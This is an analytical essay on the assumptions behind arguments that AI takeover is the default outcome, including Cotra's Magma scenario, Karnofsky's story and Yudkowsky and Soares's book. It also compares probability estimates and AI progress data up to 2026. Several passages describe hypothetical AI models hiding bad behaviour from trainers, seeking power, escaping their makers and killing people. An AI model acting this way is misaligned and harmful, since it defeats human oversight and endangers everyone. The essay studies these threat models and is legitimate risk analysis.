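Four prominent arguments that AI takeover is the default outcome assume quite different things about how people respond. Readers can look up the population and coal use that RCP8.5 assumes, but such arguments have no accompanying data file, so readers have to find the assumptions in the prose. None of the four uses the vocabulary of climate scenarios, so describing them in those terms takes some interpretation.

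### Safety effort stays basic

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra states her assumptions most explicitly. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, concludes that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three things are true. ("Transformative" AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a very different world.)

- Companies race forward. They try to build the most powerful systems they can, and they don't pause before those systems could defeat all of humanity combined, if the systems were so inclined.
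- One training method scales far. Cotra calls it human feedback on diverse tasks. A company trains a single large model on many kinds of work, from programming to forecasting, and rewards it according to human judgement and other measures, such as the score in a game. Cotra assumes that bigger models and harder tasks are enough to produce a system that can do frontier science by itself.
- Safety effort is naive. Companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

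The "naive" safety effort that Cotra describes still includes several measures. Her imaginary company, Magma, can hire more thoughtful people to rate its model, ask the model to justify its choices, set up situations that tempt it to misbehave, and penalise any bad behaviour it finds. She expects these measures to fix most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or a model that deletes an entire codebase. She leaves out methods that developers had not yet used successfully on leading models, such as giving feedback on a model's internal computations. If Magma catches the model trying to seize control, it imposes a large penalty, as it always has for bad behaviour, and Cotra thinks this would probably make the model more patient.

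The title sounds like a no-policy baseline, but the paper describes a future closer to a current-policies one, in which developers apply the safety methods of 2022 to much stronger models and add nothing new. As with the road safety figures, the right label depends on which risk the reader has in mind, because Magma does a lot about harmful behaviour in general but very little about takeover.

Cotra writes that she adopts the first and third assumptions "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. In her experience, people who ask how likely a takeover is soon end up arguing about how the world would react to warning signs. She sets that question aside to work out what would happen if the reaction were minimal, which is a proper use of a baseline. She considers the second assumption plausible enough to examine but does not defend it.

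Cotra does fear, however, that the other two assumptions in her baseline, racing and naive safety, could come true, though she doesn't forecast that they will. Many safety researchers hope that companies will slow down when their systems become dangerous. Cotra is less optimistic, because she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to press ahead and everyone else to feel some pressure to keep up. She says the racing assumption "might end up being accurate", in which case the naive safety assumption might be too, since the least careful developers would be in front.

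In other ways the story is more frightening than Cotra expects. Magma trains its model in one giant run and releases it into a world that earlier AI has hardly changed. Her main view is that progress will be slower, with companies training and using a series of models over many years. She doubts that a more realistic story would change the conclusion unless it changed one of the three assumptions. That is a big exception, because years of experience with weaker systems might make safety efforts less naive.

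She concludes only that preventing a takeover will probably take more than the basic measures, and she is not certain even of that. She does not say that prevention is "inherently extremely difficult".

Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, considers the warning signs she set aside. His "default picture" is how he imagines events unfolding "if people pay little attention" to misaligned AI. He assumes transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. He compares this to asking what destination a ship is "pointed at right now" rather than where it will end up, which is also how a projection differs from a forecast.

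People in Karnofsky's story respond, but weakly. Companies train the bad behaviour out of each model and celebrate as incidents become rarer, although the models are partly learning not to get caught. Researchers get better at reading the models' inner workings and find hints that many models are seeking power. People around the world call for a halt, but the companies carry on because each fears losing to a less careful rival. In an imagined argument between two colleagues, one refuses even to spend a larger share of the budget on safety research.

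In this respect Karnofsky assumes more than Cotra. She allows that Magma might never get a clear warning, whereas in his scenario people get many and still fail to act. The more warnings people ignore, the more their inaction needs explaining. Karnofsky's explanation is competition, which works well for a single company but less well for a government, because a government could bind all its companies at once. The reluctant colleague can reply that other countries would catch up.

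Karnofsky's story is another current-policies baseline, and he does not present it as a forecast. He says the details are very unlikely to match the future, and that misalignment could turn out to be almost no problem. He also lists ways to do better, such as common safety standards and stronger protection against the theft of AI models.

### Knowledge stays where it is

The best-known argument holds the techniques for building AI and the understanding of it fixed. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth if the builder uses "anything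 remotely like current techniques" and relies on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They repeat this claim on the book's website in *March to Stop Superintelligence*.

These conditions freeze knowledge, not policy. Suppose that governments closed every laboratory working towards superintelligence tomorrow. A catastrophe would become much less likely, but the claim would be exactly as true or false as it was before, because it is about what happens if somebody builds the thing. Now suppose that no law changed but researchers learned how to give an AI the goals they intended. The claim would no longer apply. A simple product shows the difference:

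chance of this catastrophe = chance that someone builds superintelligence with roughly today's knowledge × chance that it then kills everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the second factor is close to 1. Policy acts on the first, and in *Resources for Chapter 13*, also on the book's website, they call for a long-lasting global ban on advanced AI development. Campaigning for a ban would make little sense if they thought policy could not change.

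They do seem to expect the conditions to hold unless there is a ban. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) quotes their view that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". He also quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the intended goals, "or even try very hard". On their website, the authors call their claim the "most direct extrapolation from the knowledge, evidence, and institutional conduct" surrounding AI. Institutional conduct means how companies and governments behave, so they are extrapolating the response as well as the knowledge.

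The book's main story does the same. In it, an AI called Sable escapes its makers and takes over the world. Kraus points out that the makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. Sable then starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus objects that the book "sometimes assumes that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that public alarm may grow, but reply that humanity is not good at responding to shocks, a claim that Kraus says would take another book to establish.

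His criticism weakens the story more than the central claim, which doesn't specify how the public and governments behave before somebody builds a superintelligence. But the authors rely on the story to make a takeover seem concrete, so readers may also absorb its assumption that society will be passive.

The central claim has a different weakness. It assumes that AI will grow from today's systems into something smarter than all of humanity while human understanding of AI barely improves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence partly because AI will automate AI research. Kraus argues that AI could speed up alignment research too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a right solution from a wrong one. If either answer is correct, assuming little progress in understanding is a reasonable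 simplification. If both are wrong, they have described an odd future in which AI becomes much more powerful with almost no progress on making it safe.

It is also hard to know when the condition would stop applying, because almost any advance short of a complete solution could leave the field with something "remotely like" its present understanding. The claim would be easier to test if its proponents named a result that would make them withdraw it.

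### Governments act, and the danger remains

MIRI's governance researchers make a stronger claim about the response. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the "default" outcome of near-term superintelligence, and think it would probably lead to human extinction. They write on behalf of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not the whole institute. They consider four ways in which governments might handle advanced AI, and rate the risk of losing control in each:

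| Scenario | What governments do | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | leave AI development to companies, much as now | high |
| US National Project | the United States races to build superintelligence first and to control AI development worldwide | high |
| Threat of Sabotage | rival powers slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use it | low |

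According to Barnett and Scher, avoiding the default outcome would require countries to have the technology, laws and institutions to monitor AI development and shut it down. At some point, countries would have to use these to impose a global halt, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher give no weaker response a "low" rating. The ratings are their own judgements and have no probabilities attached.

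Barnett and Scher's baseline includes much more government response than a no-policy or current-policies baseline would. They assume the US government will eventually take advanced AI seriously and China will "wake up" and respond. They doubt the light-touch approach can last, and expect real events to resemble their scenarios somewhat. They believe a halt is achievable but see too little political will for one at present. Their default is closest to the path they expect if there is no halt.

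Most of the government action foreseen in these arguments is not meant to reduce the risk. In climate scenarios, more government involvement usually means lower emissions. In the US National Project scenario, the government becomes far more involved to get superintelligence before its rivals. Compared with Light-Touch, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse there as low rather than high, the risk of war as high rather than medium, and the risk of losing control as unchanged. More government involvement therefore won't necessarily reduce the danger.

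The argument's weakest point is its heavy reliance on "near-term". If superintelligence arrives soon, it arrives before researchers have learned much more, so the argument implicitly assumes that knowledge stays near its current level, as Yudkowsky and Soares do openly. Barnett and Scher say that alignment may take decades of work. They list its difficulty among their main disagreements with other people and refer readers elsewhere for the full argument. Someone who thinks a well-funded government project could solve the problem in a few years will reject the second "high" in the table, and the agenda offers little argument against that view.

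They also use "default" to mean the policy that governments have if they do nothing new, and they note that Light-Touch is easy to implement because it is the default in this sense. But they call loss of control the default outcome of near-term superintelligence in general, not just under that policy, and they rate the risk just as high for the US National Project, which abandons it.

### Four sets of assumptions

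| Argument | What stays fixed | What grows or changes | Kind of future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | safety effort, at basic methods; no company pauses | the size and ability of AI models | current-policies baseline, which she adopts as a starting point |
| Karnofsky | policy and safety effort, more or less, despite many warnings | AI's abilities and its use across the economy; public alarm | current-policies baseline, told as a story |
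| Yudkowsky and Soares | knowledge: techniques and understanding | AI's abilities, up to superintelligence; policy is left open | no baseline until someone adds whether anyone will build it |
| Barnett and Scher | knowledge, because superintelligence comes soon; no global halt | AI's abilities, government involvement, rivalry between states | expected path without a halt |

If a new law required every developer to use the best safety methods available, Cotra's and Karnofsky's baselines would be out of date, and both writers would have to ask whether takeover was still likely. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would not change, because the best available methods still rest on present understanding. Barnett and Scher would probably welcome the law but keep their rating, since the law would not halt anything.

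If a scientific breakthrough gave researchers a reliable way to check what an AI is aiming for, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say whether their conditions still held. Cotra's scenario would change only if companies used the method, because she assumes they take only the obvious precautions. A new fact can therefore count against one of these arguments without affecting another, even though all four conclude that the default is disaster.

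### What happens to the conditions when others repeat them

Most of the harm from Riahi's phrase for RCP8.5 came after other people shortened it to "business as usual". The book by Yudkowsky and Soares has received enough attention to check whether people have shortened its argument in a similar way.

Some writers keep the conditions. Kraus quotes them in full before criticising the book. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, also quotes them in full and adds the authors' remark that "the situation is not hopeless". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all if we built it. Before answering, Soares added the missing condition that we build it with "anything remotely like modern methods".

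Other accounts leave these conditions out. The opening of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's message as "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". That keeps "if we build it" but omits the condition about knowledge. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* goes further and says the book's authors believe that research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" which "will inevitably kill everyone". This turns a conditional claim into an unconditional prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' campaign for a ban. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, sums up MIRI's position as the belief that "we're obviously doomed".

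A third group replaces the condition with a different one. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti 2025), a Semafor news report, describes what will happen "if these firms continue along their current path". *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, says that AI will kill us all "unless current AI development is stopped, and fast". Both versions assume that people keep acting as they do now, whereas the book's condition assumes that they understand no more than they do now. In the Spectator's version, only stopping development would prevent the catastrophe, but the book's claim would also cease to apply if researchers came to understand AI much better. The reviewer has in effect merged the claim with the remedy that the authors recommend.

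Journalists are only partly to blame for this. The book's blurb warns of what will happen "unless we change course" and "on our current path", and its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes no condition about knowledge. Adding "using anything like current techniques" would have made the title worse, but people were always going to repeat the six-word title more than the full sentence. Cotra's title, by contrast, includes "without specific countermeasures", "the easiest path" and "likely".

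Dropping the condition also misrepresents Yudkowsky's argument more than his opinion. The blog post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* criticises his view that AI takeover is "more than 98% likely to happen", without the book's condition about techniques and understanding. But Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist would almost certainly be killed by AI, so the critic did not invent his unconditional pessimism. RCP8.5's designers, by contrast, had attached no likelihood to it.

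These examples show that the conditions can disappear, but they are too few, and not randomly chosen, to show how often that happens. There are far fewer of them than the hundreds of papers that Hausfather estimates mislabelled RCP8.5. Most of the examples here are reviews or news reports, where some compression is normal, rather than research that uses the claim as an input.

Barnett and Scher's citation of Cotra is a closer parallel because it appears in a research agenda. After calling loss of control the default outcome of near-term superintelligence, they refer readers to five earlier works, including "Without specific countermeasures (Cotra, 2022)". The shortened title keeps one of Cotra's conditions, but they do not mention that she also assumed racing companies and naive safety efforts, or that she declined to vouch for either assumption.

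This omission matters little for the Light-Touch scenario, where companies race with limited oversight, roughly as Cotra describes. It matters more for the US National Project. Barnett and Scher say one advantage of such a project is a central authority able to put safeguards in place. If that authority used them well, safety effort would no longer be naive, and Cotra's argument would not show that the project leads to a takeover. To support their "high" rating for the project, Barnett and Scher need the further claim that alignment is too hard even for a serious effort, which Cotra explicitly does not make.

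When they discuss how likely misalignment is to cause a loss of control, they cite three works other than Cotra's, including an essay by Yudkowsky on why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. So the default they describe does not depend only on her paper. But a reader who followed only the citation to Cotra would find a baseline that assumes current policies, while the claim it supports is about what happens even after governments respond.

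## Estimates of AI risk with and without a response

Any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what response to the risk is assumed. Toby Ord addresses this explicitly in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is 1 in 6 from all causes together and 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI. He defines an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia.

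### Two bullets, then one

Ord notes that people often estimate future risks by assuming "business as usual", by which he means that concern about the risks and the resources spent on them stay at today's levels. This is a current-policies baseline. He decided against it because people will probably respond as the risks grow, and his published figures allow for that response. Business-as-usual figures would have been "substantially higher", he writes, but misleading, because they would overstate the chance of a catastrophe.

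He compares the situation to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he thinks it will remove one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, that lowers the chance of disaster from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6, so the response he expects would remove about half of the total risk. He adds that there might just be time to remove the other bullet too.

Ord does not appear to have published a business-as-usual figure for AI alone. Doubling his 1 in 10 estimate is not a reliable way to get one, because his totals of 1 in 6 with a response and 1 in 3 without one cover all the risks together, and a response might work much better against pandemics than against AI. The totals set only rough limits on the AI figure. If the risks are independent, everything except AI adds up to about 7.4%, because 1 − (0.90 × 0.926) is about 1 in 6. The business-as-usual figure for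 AI is then still 10% if the expected response does nothing about AI, and about 28% if the response works only on AI.

Ord also warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The choice of baseline changes the estimates by less than that, but quoting a business-as-usual figure as a forecast always makes the danger look larger.

He explained the 10% to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future:

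0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Among possible responses, a ban would lower the first factor and better alignment research would lower the second. Ord's 20% is the figure comparable to estimates from writers who assume very advanced AI will be built.

In the same interview, Ord doubts that an obvious danger would deter developers as reliably as people might hope, even though nobody would switch on a system that was certain to cause disaster. He expects the evidence to stay unclear, so that some developers put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who think it is small go ahead. Countries also built nuclear weapons knowing what the weapons could do. So in his estimate, he expects a substantial but not universal response.

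In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord saw no clear overall direction in how AI risk had changed. He counted faster racing between companies as bad and governments' growing interest as good. When governments founded AI safety institutes in 2023, they changed the measures in force, so anyone with a current-policies estimate had to recalculate it. An expected-path estimate should change only if the response is stronger or weaker than the forecaster had expected.

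In the same talk, Ord says the world is clearly not on RCP8.5, and credits humanity's actions with lowering emissions below business as usual. He doesn't say by how much, so a listener who took RCP8.5 as the business-as-usual case would give those actions too much credit. The missing bullet raises a similar problem, because if the century ends safely, it will be hard to tell whether people lowered the risk or it was lower from the start.

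The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reversed Ord's carefully stated condition when it reported his 1 in 6 as the chance of human extinction "if we don't move to reduce these threats". The 1 in 6 assumes that people do move to reduce them. The error makes the danger of inaction look about half as large as Ord thinks it is, which is the opposite direction to the mistake with RCP8.5. The word "extinction" is also wrong. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI would cause extinction, since an AI that had gone badly wrong might still keep people around.

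It is also unclear which kinds of AI catastrophe Ord's 10% estimate for "unaligned AI" includes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* distinguishes five that the term could cover, ranging from a system that seizes power to one that faithfully serves a malicious owner. Ord concentrates on the first but mentions others. If the 10% leaves some out, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

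### "Without additional intervention"

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more optimistic estimate in an interview with the research group AI Impacts, putting the chance that things would go well by default at 90%. Each report of that estimate worded its condition differently.

| Version | Effort left out | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The interviewer's question | "us doing safety research or something like that" | "things go well" |
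| A published summary | any "additional intervention" | AI systems are "safe" |
| A later, more exact version | work by "current longtermists" | AI does not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" |

Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and some work on AI risk for that reason. Shah said the last version was the best of the three. It is also by far the narrowest, since an AI-assisted dictatorship would not count against it. One reader pointed out that if 90% were right for all three versions, there would be almost no chance of AI going badly in any way other than extinction, which seems much too strong. Shah had considered only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own. He advised against taking the number too seriously and said he might have answered 80% or 95% on another day.

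Shah's default "without additional intervention" includes a good deal of intervention, although the phrase sounds like a no-policy baseline. He expects many people to weigh in on any decision as important as building very powerful AI, with a high level of caution overall. Longtermists are one of several groups arguing for more care. His 90% therefore applies to something close to the expected path, but without the longtermists' work.

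When he included that work, Shah supposed that it might halve the risk, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. He called the second number "very made up", even more so than the first. He thought a surprisingly large extra effort might lower the risk only to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, because additional work would bring diminishing returns. In the same discussion, he said he should probably add about 5 percentage points to the 1 in 10 estimate and 4 to the 1 in 20 estimate to allow for a sudden jump in AI abilities, which would make them roughly 15% and 9%.

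Shah and Ord disagreed about the risk, even though Shah's original estimate and Ord's were both 10%. Ord's figure accounts for the likely response and for the chance that nobody builds such an AI this century. To compare their views on a similar basis, Shah set his 1 in 20 against Ord's 1 in 5, a fourfold difference. With Shah's revised figure, the difference is a little over twofold. People who cited Shah as an optimist also tended to miss that he thought the risk ought to be below 1%, so he considered even a 10% risk far too high.

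According to Shah, Ord thinks unconditional estimates are clearer, because it is usually uncertain what a condition covers. The reports of the 90% estimate support him. But an unconditional estimate cannot show how much a response would reduce the risk, which takes at least two estimates, one with the response and one without.

### Adding up the responses

An unconditional estimate is a weighted average:

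overall risk = the sum, over all possible responses, of (chance of the response × risk under that response)

Every number in the following example is invented.

| Response | Chance of this response | Risk of AI takeover under it | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Current measures continue | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Strong response | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

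The forecast is 16%. A writer who reports only the first row, and lets readers take it for a forecast, overstates the risk by a factor of 2.5; doing the same with the second row overstates it by a factor of 1.25. An argument like Cotra's, which assumes basic safety measures and no pause, covers only one row, so it can be entirely correct about that row without establishing the overall risk.

Two people can agree about every risk in the third column and still make different forecasts. If one of them thinks there is a 50% chance of no response, a 30% chance that current measures continue and a 20% chance of a strong response, the total rises to 27%. Their disagreement is about politics, so arguing about how AI systems learn their goals would do little to resolve it.

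The example also shows how an advocate can overstate the benefit of extra work. If a foundation funded a programme that guaranteed the strong response, the programme would remove 35 percentage points of risk relative to the first row but only 11 relative to the forecast, because other people would probably have done some of the work anyway. The climate example calculates avoided harm in the same way, but with costs instead of probabilities.

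If several groups measure from the first row, they count the same reduction more than once. AI companies could say that their current measures cut the risk from 40% to 20%, a reduction of 20 points. If the foundation also claims its 35 points, the two claims add up to 55 points, which is more than the original risk of 40%.

A real programme would not guarantee a strong response. If it raised the chance of one from 40% to 50%, its value would depend on what would have happened otherwise. It would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points if the strong response replaced current measures (a tenth of the difference between 20% and 5%), and by 3.5 points if it replaced no response. A funder therefore needs to know which of the two the strong response is likely to replace.

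The formula can mislead because governments are more likely to respond strongly if AI looks dangerous, so the futures with a strong response may be the ones in which the problem was hardest to begin with. Similarly, patients who take a powerful drug are often sicker than those who don't, even when the drug works. For a forecast, the third column should give the risk in the futures where the response happens. To judge a policy, a government needs to know how much the response would reduce the risk in the same future, which is a different number and harder to estimate.

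### What the surveys asked

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) describes an August 2020 survey in which 75 of 135 invited researchers in AI safety and governance took part. One of the people who ran the survey later released two figures for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, one with and one without one community's future work.

| Condition | Mean | Median |
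|---|---|---|
| None stated | 23% | 10% |
| No further work or investment from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, and no other important change | 32% | 25% |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and "rationality" here refers to an overlapping online community. These answers are the closest thing to an estimate, from more than one person, of how much a response would reduce the risk. By the mean figures, the community's future work lowers the risk by about 9 points. The medians differ by 15 points, but that difference is less informative because the median respondent may not be the same person on both questions. Many respondents also work in or near the community and may overrate its usefulness.

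The lower row assumes that companies, governments and other researchers carry on as they would have done, so it is not a no-policy baseline. It also includes the effects of the community's past work.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran another survey in 2021, and 44 of about 117 people replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. The question did not specify what response to AI risk to assume, and it set no time limit.

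In his other question, Bensinger asked for the chance that the future would be drastically worse because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. "Enough" meant something like ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. Shah had removed some of the response to see how much worse things would get, whereas Bensinger added the largest response he could imagine to see how much better they would get. One respondent answered 15%, assuming that the researchers would hand their instructions to whoever was building the AI, who might ignore them. That respondent would have doubled the estimate, to about 30%, if the researchers were building the AI themselves.

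The median was three times as high in Bensinger's survey as in the 2020 one, even though his question covered fewer kinds of catastrophe. His sample included more MIRI staff, who were very pessimistic, but the median was still 26% without them and the people who gave no affiliation. The format may also have mattered, because the 2020 survey offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger let people enter any number. The gap between the surveys was about as large as the effect of removing a whole community's work, so comparing conditions across surveys is unreliable.

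More recent researchers have not solved the problem with the wording. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in this field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question set a deadline but did not mention a response or limit the cause to AI.

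The question is most naturally read as being about the expected path, and some respondents evidently read it that way. One predicted the response, writing that competition between companies and countries meant people would build superintelligence. But nobody can tell how many of the others imagined present efforts continuing unchanged. The outcome was also unclear. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that this might not make the future bad.

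The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into misaligned AI takeover. The average answer leaned slightly towards fewer (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). That doesn't contradict the 25% estimate, because a risk can be large even if another dollar or researcher would barely reduce it. Some respondents may also have assumed that more resources for one problem meant fewer for another. Both results depend on who was invited, and one critic thought the invitation list covered perhaps 30% of the thinking on these subjects.

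### Putting the response inside the estimate

Another approach is to give the response its own place in the calculation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable any system that tried. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

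chance of destruction = chance that no barrier stops AI × chance that no ban does × chance that alignment fails × chance that oversight fails

Each factor assumes that the earlier protections have failed. Cappelen and colleagues fill in the formula for several imaginary people. Because the ban has its own factor, a reader can remove it by dividing the result by the chance that no ban succeeds. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows the result of that division.

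| Imaginary person | Chance of a successful ban | Chance of destruction | Same, with no ban possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27.0% |
| Fan of a ban | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

For the moderate optimist, the possibility of a ban halves the risk, much as the expected response does for Ord. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because a ban may fail when countries cooperate badly, and that would make oversight harder too. A future in which nobody needed or tried a ban might be better run.

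The rest of the response is harder to remove. Oversight is mostly something people do, but alignment could succeed through hard work or luck, and the formula combines these two possibilities in a single factor. So even this method does not produce an estimate that fully excludes the effect of policy.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives barriers and bans together an 80% chance of success must also give alignment and oversight together more than 75% to get below that. This is a fair challenge to confident optimists, but the result depends on how the problem is divided up. The moderate optimist gets a risk of 6.25% by giving each of four protections an even chance. With three protections the risk would be 12.5%, and with five it would be about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be other ways to survive, which they leave out.

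They also recognize that one response can make another less likely. They think a serious accident is the most likely cause of a ban, so safety work that prevents accidents might reduce the chance of one. The philosopher Vredenburgh replies that some harm builds up without an early accident to warn anyone. For instance, banks can grow more fragile for years while each can still borrow its way out of trouble. People may then respond very late. Vredenburgh adds that stopping AI from becoming more powerful would not end this kind of danger, because systems already in use could keep weakening the institutions that depend on them.

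Scenario writers usually give no probabilities, which makes their assumptions easier to see. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor or many control it. The paper lists the assumptions behind each scenario, so it is closer to the documentation of a climate pathway than the arguments about AI takeover are.

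The list of assumptions for the "Plateau" scenario covers data, investment, the reliability of AI agents and the pace of adoption, but not how governments respond to danger, which appears only in the story. In one of the two endings, officials ignore warnings about a freely available model until criminals use it for mass hacking, then hurriedly ban the publication of large models. A reader who checked only the list would miss the assumption that most shapes that ending.

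CFG also states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even the AI that already exists would change work and culture as more people adopted it. This claim is about whether daily life stays the same, not whether people act against a risk. A current-policies baseline for AI is still possible, because the rules can stay fixed while everything they apply to changes.

### What an estimate has to state

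A reader needs four pieces of information to use a probability of AI catastrophe.

1. The outcome. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to run their own lives, but not the loss of political control alone. Some AI takeovers would therefore not count as destruction in their table.
2. The horizon. In the 2020 survey, the median was 10% for a catastrophe at any time, but 5% for one within 50 years.
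3. The response assumed. It may be none, the measures already in force, or whatever the forecaster expects.
4. Whose extra effort the estimate excludes, if anyone's. "Without intervention" could refer to one research community or to every government on Earth.

| Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Response assumed | Effort excluded | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | the likely one | none | 10% |
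| Shah, first version | extinction caused by AI working against people | not stated | the likely one from everybody else | longtermists' | 10% |
| Clarke and colleagues' survey, median | existential catastrophe due to AI | any time | not stated | none | 10% |
| Summit survey, median | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | not stated | none | 25% |

The first three figures are identical, but they are estimates of different things. A complete statement, using the invented numbers from earlier and adding a date, might read: "I think there is a 16% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, counting everyone's likely response, and a 40% chance if nobody responds." Someone who disagrees can then say which part they dispute.

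## How the assumed AI futures compare with events up to 2026

RCP8.5 lost credibility when people compared its assumptions, especially about coal, with what was happening. The arguments that AI takeover is the default outcome also depend on assumptions, such as how fast AI improves and how hard companies work on safety. The record for checking these covers only a few years, and much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and investigates their risks. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote one of the arguments, now works there.

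### How fast AI has improved

None of the four arguments comes with a curve like the one for coal in RCP8.5, and the closest equivalent is a date, so the comparison is rough. In 2022 Cotra thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years. She also saw "a significant chance" that it would come very soon, and put the chance of its arriving within ten years at more than 5%. Her story about the company Magma assumed faster progress than she expected.

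Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, which was five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found that progress on all but one sped up around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. On the exception, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

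METR also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. It originally estimated that this length doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The newest measurement, pretraining loss, is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026,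 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss figures use natural logarithms, the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between used to shrink by 2% a year and now shrinks by 14%.

There are several reasons not to extend the steeper line:

- OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In that case the average over the whole period is a better guide. On the two fitted lines it comes to just under 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one.
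- The measurement may be faulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.
- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If those are Epoch's scores, as seems likely, the gap is about a year and a half of progress that the loss curve missed.

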